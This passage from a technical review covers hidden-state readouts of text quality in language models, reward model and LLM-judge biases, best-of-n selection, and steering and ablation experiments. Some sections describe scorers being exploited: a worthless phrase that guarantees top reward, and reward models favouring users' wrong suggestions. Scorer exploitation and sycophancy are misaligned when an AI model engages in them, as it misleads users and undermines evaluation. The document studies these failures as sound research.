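| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa did no better than guessing on short answers, so its score of 83.7 per cent came from favouring long ones. The newer models favoured short answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected.

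The correction removes one direction from the hidden states. Fein and colleagues take the mean difference between the long and short correct answers and scale it to length 1. Calling this direction p, they replace each hidden state h with

h′ = h − (p·h)p

For a linear readout, this is equivalent to keeping the hidden states unchanged and replacing the weights w with w − (w·p)p. The long and short answers used to compute p then get the same average score. In the table, the correction nearly closed the gap for Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. It also brought DeBERTa back to chance level, as expected if DeBERTa's scores depended only on length.

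The texts used to find p must differ in the unwanted feature but not in quality. In the earlier example, a mean difference gave quality a weight of 3 and formality a weight of 2. If p points exactly along formality, (0, 1), the correction leaves (3, 0), as intended. But if the formal examples were also better written, p might be (0.6, 0.8), and the correction would leave (0.96, −0.72). Quality would lose about two thirds of its weight, and the readout would score formal texts lower. Fein and colleagues avoided this by using correct answers in both groups.

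The method also reduced the penalty for expressing doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. After the correction, the loss was at most 1.8 points, and two models did slightly better with the doubt included. Applying the corrections for length, position and doubt together lowered average accuracy on a general test of reward models only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

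Removing a direction failed for sycophancy. Even on questions they could otherwise get right, the models preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user 24 to 63 per cent of the time. Agreeing with the user is sometimes right, and removing a direction for agreement often removed this helpful agreement as well. For the AllenAI model on maths questions, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76 to 89 per cent after the removal, while the rate at which correct suggestions helped the model fell from 96 to 28 per cent.

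Fein and colleagues also found that the rewards depend on whose style a text resembles. For example, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's rewards had a correlation of 0.37 with how much more typical a text was of another Qwen model than of other language models. The researchers think this bias, like sycophancy, is too complex for a linear correction. Their evidence for this is weaker, because after they removed one direction, a linear classifier's AUROC for style fell to between 0.53 and 0.62, compared with between 0.51 and 0.77 for length, which they consider easy to correct.

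### Irrelevant remarks

A single sentence next to a text can also change its score. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven prompted judges answers to 4,500 questions, with and without cues irrelevant to quality. One cue was the label "GPT-2:" in front of an answer, and another was a statement that 87 per cent of reviewers found it unhelpful.

Negative cues lowered the average score by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B) on a scale from 1 to 10. Positive cues had little effect overall and sometimes lowered the score. For example, a note that most reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score on all nine benchmarks.

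Xu and colleagues examined the hidden states of three of the judges, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. The unmodified answers formed a tight cluster, and most of the modified ones lay outside it, whether the cue was positive or negative. Each type of cue shifted the hidden state mainly along three to five directions, and adding one of these directions to the hidden state also changed the judge's score.

Unlike authorship in the Wikipedia texts, these cues did not show up along the leading principal components, where modified and unmodified answers were mixed together. Those components covered more than 80 per cent of the variance. Keeping only them might therefore remove the cues, but a supervised probe on the full hidden states could still use the cues if they accompanied good ratings.

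Xu and colleagues also predicted from the hidden states whether a negative cue would lower the judge's written score for an answer by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used for fitting, a linear predictor had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read the text. A more flexible predictor did better on the benchmarks used for fitting but reached only 0.75 on the new ones. Xu and colleagues did not fit a quality readout, so their results don't show how much such cues would affect one.

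Anyone with a linear readout could find out by adding a cue to a text and computing

change in score = w·(h with cue − h without cue)

Scoring a text with and without a remark about reviewers shows how much the remark changes the score. This test requires no human ratings, because the rest of the text stays the same. If the remark changes the score as much as the typical difference between a good text and a bad one, the readout isn't safe to use on texts that might contain such remarks. The same test works for formatting, or for length if the added words contribute nothing.

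### What each check rules out

The table lists five common checks. The first, a bag-of-words baseline, is a linear model whose only input is how often each word occurs in a text.

| Check | What a good result rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a length-only or bag-of-words baseline | length or vocabulary explains all of the accuracy | the readout still gives them some weight |
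| Test on pairs matched for a feature | that feature explains the accuracy on those pairs | every feature left unmatched |
| Fit the same probe to random labels | the probe succeeds by memorising texts | any feature that really accompanies the labels |
| Test on a held-out source | the readout depends on one dataset's peculiarities | features that accompany quality in every source |
| Remove a feature's direction | the readout needs that direction | nonlinear traces, and features nobody thought of |

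The mixed readout in the length example passes the first check, beating the length-only baseline by 4 points, but it still relies heavily on length. Matching works only if the researcher knows which features to match. In the stories that *JudgeBreak* probably used, the human and machine versions had similar lengths, but this did not control for authorship.

The third check comes from research on grammar. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label, so Hewitt and Liang subtract its accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one. Researchers don't all agree about such comparisons, and *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), a paper on syntax in language models, lists the choice of baselines among the field's disputes.

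A control with random scores would be useful for rated texts when the same text appears in many pairs. One could give each of Newsroom's 420 rated summaries a random score, label every pair by these scores, and split the pairs at random into training and test sets. If a probe did well on the test pairs, it must have memorised individual summaries. Its test accuracy would show how much having the same summaries in both sets could have helped the supervised probes of Maiya and colleagues.

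A control task can't reveal that a probe is reading only length. Its random labels are unrelated to both length and quality, so a length-only probe would score poorly on it, as a good quality probe should, and would look just as trustworthy. Using a simple probe limits memorisation, but a linear probe can pick up length or question difficulty as easily as quality. A similar objection therefore applies to Li and colleagues' argument that their simple probes ensure that any predictive signal reflects the small model's own semantics.

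Quality-scoring studies have relied mostly on testing with text from new sources, as RepEval and Chi and colleagues' essay-probe study did. RepEval's comparison with 2,000 random vectors shows that the direction matters but not why it works, so it does not serve as a random-label control. Fewer studies use baselines made from surface features. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan used one and found that their probes added little to simple length measures on new datasets.

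Maiya and colleagues tested their readouts on other datasets but reported neither a length-only baseline nor a random-label control. Their best evidence that the readouts don't rely on shortcuts is the LLMBar test, in which misleading answers usually hurt the readouts much less than they hurt prompting. They found broadly the same pattern in five models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and the readouts' advantage over prompting was especially clear in the smallest.

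This suggests that the readouts depend less than prompted judges do on whatever makes the misleading answers attractive. The readouts still lost accuracy, either because they use some of the same features or because the pairs are harder. A length-only baseline on each subset would help separate the two explanations. If length predicted the right answer on the ordinary pairs and the wrong one on the misleading pairs, reliance on length would be a likely explanation for the lost accuracy.

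### Picking the best of many texts

Scorers are often used for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the scorer picks one. Choosing among these answers is harder than judging ordinary pairs, because the highest-scoring answer is often one that the scorer overrates.

Suppose each score is the sum of the answer's quality and an unrelated error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 64 scores will be about 3.3 above the average. Choosing that answer still improves the quality the user gets, but by only half that amount, because the other half is error.

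Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers can do harm if the scorer badly overrates a rare kind of answer. If one answer in 100 contains a worthless phrase that guarantees the highest score, the chance that an answer with the phrase is selected is 4 per cent with 4 answers, 15 per cent with 16 and 47 per cent with 64. A test on 100 ordinary answers would contain about one example and could easily miss the problem.

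*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about rare exploits. It also cites a bound on how far selection can move the answers away from the model's usual ones. Their divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

For 64 answers the bound is about 3.2. Selection also can't produce an answer that the model would never write. These limits aren't very reassuring, because selection can raise the worthless phrase in the example from 1 per cent of answers to 47 per cent and stay within the bound.

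The most direct test of selection with hidden states comes from Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*. Their method, SWIFT, joins the hidden states from all layers for each token and computes two linear outputs, a reward r and a weight g between 0 and 1. The answer's score is the weighted average

R = Σ gr / Σ g

Because the score is an average, extra tokens don't raise it by themselves. Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight answers to each, labelled correct or incorrect. The table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were correct on 500 other school maths questions, when Llama-3.2-3B wrote the answers. Picking an answer at random gives 53.0 per cent. The other scorers are reward models that take the text as input.

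| Scorer | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 80.0 | 86.4 | 87.6 |
| Eurus-7B, fine-tuned on the same kind of data | 79.2 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| Skywork-Llama3.1-8B | 77.2 | 81.8 | 85.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 54.8 | 49.8 | 43.4 |

With Math-Shepherd, choosing from more answers made the results worse, and its top-scoring answer out of 64 did much worse than a random pick. We would expect this from a scorer that gives its highest scores to wrong answers. SWIFT kept improving, though more slowly. On competition maths with the same model, its accuracy rose from 49.8 to 54.6 per cent and then fell to 53.6, so most of the benefit came from the first 16 answers.

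SWIFT was trained on answers from the same model, and to the same kind of questions, as the answers it had to choose from, so it had already seen typical mistakes labelled as mistakes. The fine-tuned Eurus model had similar training and did nearly as well on school maths, though not on competition maths. A quality readout would often lack such closely matched training data, for example if it were fitted to old summaries and then used to choose among a new model's drafts. Mathematical correctness is also easier to define than good writing.

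*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* comes closer to text quality. The 2026 paper fits a linear reward to the hidden states of a frozen Gemma 2 model and uses it to choose the best of eight chatbot replies. However, two reward models, rather than people, judged the choices. One was the Skywork-Llama-8B model in which Fein and colleagues found biases about length, doubt and agreement with the user. If the linear reward had similar biases, that model would score them as quality.

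Fein and colleagues also tried their length correction on best-of-64 selection. On school maths, average accuracy across the five reward models rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent. The average for the other four hardly changed, because length already had little influence on their selections.

Length bias should be measured within each prompt, because selection compares answers to the same prompt. In the experiment, an earlier correction method reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all prompts were pooled. Within prompts, however, the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Removing the length direction lowered it to 0.04.

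Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth (2026) added a length penalty while training a language model to maximise a reward. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The paper proves that sometimes no test on the original texts can distinguish a successful correction from one that merely shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every text is known. Approving a scorer for selection therefore requires people to rate the texts it selects, as well as the original ones.

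## Whether the model uses the direction

A direction can give accurate quality scores even if the model doesn't use it. For example, a probe can read a text's length from hidden states even if the model ignores length when grading. Researchers test whether the model uses a direction by shifting the hidden states along it and checking whether the output changes. When Maiya and colleagues did this with their readouts, the models' verdicts hardly changed. Other researchers have changed models' ratings by shifting hidden states, but mostly along directions they hadn't fitted to human ratings.

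### Removing and adding a direction

To remove a direction p from a hidden state x, one subtracts the part of x that lies along p, as in Fein and colleagues' length correction. For a p of any length, the formula is

x′ = x − (x·p / p·p)p

If x = (3, 1) and p = (1, 1), then x·p = 4 and p·p = 2, so we subtract 2p and get x′ = (1, −1). The projection of x′ onto p is zero. The projection becomes zero for every other text too, so a readout along p gives every text the same score.

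Steering adds a multiple of p instead:

x′ = x + αp

With α = 1, the hidden state becomes (4, 2).

Suppose the model's rating is the first number in the hidden state minus the second. The rating is 2 for the original hidden state, and removing or adding p doesn't change it, so the model doesn't use p. If the rating is instead just the first number, removing p lowers it from 3 to 1 and adding p raises it from 3 to 4, so the model does use p.

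Removing a direction and steering along it can give conflicting results when a model stores the same information in more than one place. Suppose both numbers in a hidden state measure quality, and the model compares texts by adding them up. A good text at (2, 2) then scores 4, and a worse one at (1, 1) scores 2. Removing p = (1, 0) leaves (0, 2) and (0, 1), so the good text still scores higher, which shows that the model can rank the two texts correctly without p. But adding 3p to the worse text moves it to (4, 1) and raises its score to 5, above the good text's 4, which shows that a push along p can still change the ranking.

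Steering can also give a false positive, because adding a large vector in almost any direction disrupts a model's calculations. Researchers therefore compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same length.

### Removing the readout's direction

Maiya and colleagues ran the removal test on MT-Bench. They prompted five models to choose the better of two answers. They removed the readout's direction from the last token's hidden state after every layer and after the final normalisation step. The table shows how much the F1 of the prompted verdicts changed.

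| Model | Supervised probe's direction removed | PCA direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.00 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The largest change was an improvement, which Maiya and colleagues take as evidence that the models do not use these directions when they judge answers.

One explanation they offer is that, in a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions may separate better answers from worse ones, and a probe finds only one of them. The model could reach the same verdict from the others, as in the example with two copies of quality. F1 depends only on which answer wins, so it would not change even if removing the direction had halved the model's preference for the winner in every pair. The change in the probabilities of "1" and "2" would be a more sensitive measure.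 One could also fit a new probe after the removal. If it worked about as well as the old one, other directions must also carry the information, and one could keep removing directions until the probes failed or the verdicts changed.

Their other explanation, mentioned in the section on transfer, is that the readouts track the model's belief in an answer already stated. The readouts use the hidden state at the token "1" or "2", whereas a prompted model chooses that token from the hidden state one token earlier. A direction that represents agreement with a stated answer might have no role at that earlier token, because the text doesn't contain an answer yet.

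This second explanation seems especially plausible because it fits the PCA readouts' good transfer between criteria. But it limits what the test can show, because the models might still use the direction to assess an answer once it is in the text, even if they can choose an answer without it at the last token. Maiya and colleagues also appear to have removed a single direction, found in the last layer, from all the layers, though it may not represent the same thing in an early layer. A stronger test would use a separate direction for each layer, found at the token just before the answer.

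### Adding a direction fitted to human grades

*Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) fitted probes at that earlier token in 25 base models with up to 10 billion parameters, using 75 responses from an English test for Taiwanese college students. For the longest of the three writing tasks, ridge probes predicted the human grades with an average R² of 0.77 at the best layer.

Steering the models along the probe's direction while they graded essays raised the probability-weighted grade by an average of 0.13 points on scales with a maximum of 5 or 6. So a direction fitted to human grades can affect a model's own grades, but the effect was small.

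Directions for individual criteria had larger effects. To find them, Huang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite 26 good responses so that each version was worse on one criterion, such as grammar or cohesion. Two trained raters correctly identified the degraded criterion every time. The direction for a criterion was the average hidden state of the originals minus that of the degraded versions. Adding the direction raised the grades of degraded responses by 0.17 to 0.36 points for five of the six criteria. Adding the direction for the sixth, the relevance of the argument, had no detectable effect.

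The strongest direction was the one for spelling and punctuation. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' grades may depend more on surface features of the language than on the quality information a probe can extract. If so, a readout could agree with human graders better than the model's own grades do, because it uses information the model makes little use of when grading. But each criterion's direction came from only 5 to 12 pairs of texts, and the models were poor graders, with a median correlation of 0.41 between their grades and the human ones.

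The directions were also not specific to their criteria. Adding the vocabulary direction to a response with bad grammar helped about as much as adding the grammar direction. On average, the matching direction helped by only 0.007 points more, less than 2 per cent of its effect. When Huang and colleagues removed the component that all the criteria shared, what remained no longer raised the grades. In Chi and colleagues' essay probes, the directions for different traits were also similar within a task. These results suggest that a direction labelled "organisation" may mostly measure general quality.

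### Adding and subtracting biases

Xu and colleagues steered judges along the directions of irrelevant cues, such as a statement that most reviewers disliked an answer. Adding a cue's direction to the hidden state of an answer without the cue lowered the answer's score, as the cue itself would. Subtracting the direction from the hidden state of an answer with the cue nearly restored the original score. They chose the steering strength to shift scores as much as possible while keeping at least 93 per cent of the judge's outputs valid and largely preserving the ranking of the answers.

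Random directions of the same length shifted the scores by at most a tenth as much. The direction for a different cue had 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of a random direction, but less than half the effect of the matching one. The biases therefore share some of their influence on the score, but unlike the essay criteria, they also have substantial effects of their own.

Xu and colleagues built their directions from answers whose scores had shifted markedly when the cue was added. This gave the directions an advantage over the ones that Maiya and colleagues removed, because they were derived from changes in the judge's own output. A supervised probe on MT-Bench is trained only to match people's votes, and nothing in that training favours a direction that the model uses.

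Xu and colleagues conclude that pushing along these directions is enough to change scores, but they don't conclude that judges normally produce biased scores through these directions alone. They tested biases rather than quality, so their results don't show that a quality direction would have the same influence.

### Individual neurons

Some researchers intervene on individual neurons instead. A neuron corresponds to one coordinate, so setting it to zero removes the direction with a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else. Zuo and colleagues identified neurons whose activity correlates strongly with essay scores, and report that their behaviour is sensitive to targeted intervention. Their abstract doesn't include effect sizes or describe how the interventions changed the essay scores, so this is weaker evidence than the steering experiments.

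*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fewer than 1 per cent of a model's neurons were enough to predict the reward expected from its current state. Interventions supported the conclusion that these neurons are specific to reward. Expected reward concerns whether the model is likely to succeed at a task, which is different from how well a text is written.

### Where the verdict forms

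To locate the step at which a quality problem affects the rating, Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, studied two 7- to 8-billion-parameter models trained as judges, Themis and Prometheus. GPT-4o inserted one error, such as a wrong name or verb tense, into each of several hundred news summaries. The researchers then ran a judge on the faulty summary while replacing the output of one component with its output for the original summary. They measured the effect as

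(patched − faulty) / (original − faulty)

where each term is the judge's output in that run. If the original gets an expected rating of 4.5, the faulty version 3 and the patched run 4.2, the effect is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, so that component carries most of the information about the error.

Both judges have 32 layers. Early layers registered the error where it occurred, and attention heads carried information about it to the last token, mainly in layers 13 to 15 in Themis and over a wider range in Prometheus. After that, most of the computation took place in the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. When Vasava and Jiang converted the last token's hidden states into word probabilities, the ratings "1" to "5" had almost no probability until about layer 22. The rating emerged sharply at layer 26 in Themis, layer 25 in Prometheus, and layer 28 in the base model from which Themis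 was trained.

A readout from the middle layers may therefore use information about a text's flaws before the model's rating is fixed, while one from the last layers may largely reproduce the rating the model is about to output. This would fit the results of Huang and colleagues, whose probes typically lost about a third of their R² between the best layer and the last. However, Vasava and Jiang kept only summaries whose rating changed when the error was added, so their results don't explain why other errors leave a judge's rating unchanged.

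### A shared evaluator

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model uses the same components to judge a text when it must answer with a label such as "yes" or "no" instead of a rating. The researchers tested five chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on five tasks, including rating grammar, the similarity of two sentences and the helpfulness of chatbot replies.

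The researchers found a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, that mattered for both kinds of answer, and named it the latent evaluator. Other components mattered for only one kind and seemed to convert the judgement into the required format. Disabling connections in the latent evaluator one after another eventually made the ratings collapse.

Feldhus and colleagues also took the average difference between high-rated and low-rated cases in the grammar task and added it while the models rated sentence similarity. Qwen2.5-7B's average rating rose from 2.86 to 4.95. In a similar test on another model, ten sets of random directions all lowered the ratings. The researchers conclude that different tasks share one direction for judgement.

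The standard deviation of Qwen2.5-7B's ratings fell from 1.40 to 0.03, so it gave nearly every pair a 5, whether or not the sentences were similar. A direction that only made the model write "5" would have had the same effect. When the researchers took the direction from yes-or-no prompts instead, the average similarity rating rose by at most 0.43 points in any model and fell in three of the five. They attribute this failure to the conversion step, but the yes-or-no direction could also have failed because the successful direction was partly specific to writing high numbers.

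Feldhus and colleagues copied the latent evaluator's full activity from a prompt that earned a 5 into a yes-or-no prompt about a bad case. The results are their best evidence for a judgement that doesn't depend on the format. On three tasks, the copying switched Qwen2.5-7B to the positive label in at least 99 per cent of cases, and the model never wrote "5". The same intervention worked in at most 25 per cent of cases in Llama-3.1-8B, and on only one of the five tasks in Gemma-3-27B. Feldhus and colleagues believe these two models convert judgements differently, but the models may instead share less of the judgement between formats.

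### What this means for the scores

A readout's scores can be accurate even if removing its direction doesn't change the model's written verdicts. If a readout agrees with editors on 80 per cent of new story pairs, a failed removal test doesn't change that figure, because the readout's accuracy depends only on how the hidden states vary with quality.

The failed test does weaken the stronger claim that the readout reveals the model's own opinion of the text. Maiya and colleagues describe their method as a way to access a model's latent knowledge. But the readout may combine information that the model never uses to compare stories. So if the readout scores story A higher and the model writes that story B is better, this doesn't show that the model knew A was better and failed to express it. Labelled examples can show which verdict is more reliable, but not which is the model's real view. For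 the same reason, a school shouldn't use a readout to explain a grade that a prompted model gave an essay, unless interventions show that the grade depends on the readout's direction.

A direction can causally influence a model's scores and still be a poor measure of quality. The directions that Xu and colleagues added strongly influenced scores, even though they represented cues that should not have affected them.

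### Would a direction the model uses transfer better?

Scores may generalise better if the model itself uses the direction to judge texts. Language models learn from an enormous variety of texts, so a direction that a model relies on to judge them probably has a fairly stable meaning. A probe fitted to a few thousand ratings may instead find a direction that matches quality only in the rated texts.

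A direction the model doesn't use could transfer as well as one it does use, if it is a by-product of the same calculation. If a model always stores a second copy of its assessment that no later computation uses, a score read from that copy will be right whenever the original assessment is. Scores from a direction the model does use will also reproduce the model's mistakes, such as a bias against informal writing.

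The results of Maiya and colleagues offer little support for the idea that directions transfer better because the model uses them. Their PCA readouts transferred between datasets much better than most of their supervised probes, but removing either kind of direction had almost no effect. The comparison is imperfect because they ran the removal test on MT-Bench and the transfer tests on six other datasets, and the removal test may have targeted the wrong token.

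Feldhus and colleagues came closer to testing whether a direction gives better scores when the model causally uses it. They searched within one attention head for a direction that could transfer a rating between texts. When the first text's projection onto this direction is copied into the model's run on a second text, the model should give the second text the first one's rating. They then used the projection as a score and compared it with a ridge probe fitted to human labels. The table gives Spearman correlations with those labels, averaged over the five models.

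| Score | Sentence similarity | Yelp reviews | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rating | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Probability-weighted rating | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Ridge probe | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Direction found by intervention | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

The direction found by intervention did worse than the probe on the first two tasks and slightly better on chatbot replies, where there were only 200 labelled examples. Feldhus and colleagues point out that the search used the model's own ratings as its target, not human ones. But they had used human labels to choose the pairs of texts, so the method still relied on some labels. The probe also used the whole hidden state rather than the output of one head, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of whether the model uses the direction. Both readouts were tested on the kind of text used to find them, so transfer to other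 kinds of text wasn't tested.

None of these studies tested whether directions with more influence on a model's verdicts transfer better. Chi and colleagues' essay probes would suit a first test because each of 1,024 attention heads has its own probe. One could steer the model along each probe's direction, record how much the model's own grades change, and then test all the probes on a new essay task. If influence on the verdicts helps a direction transfer, then among probes that fit the training essays equally well, those with larger steering effects should agree better with the grades on the new task.
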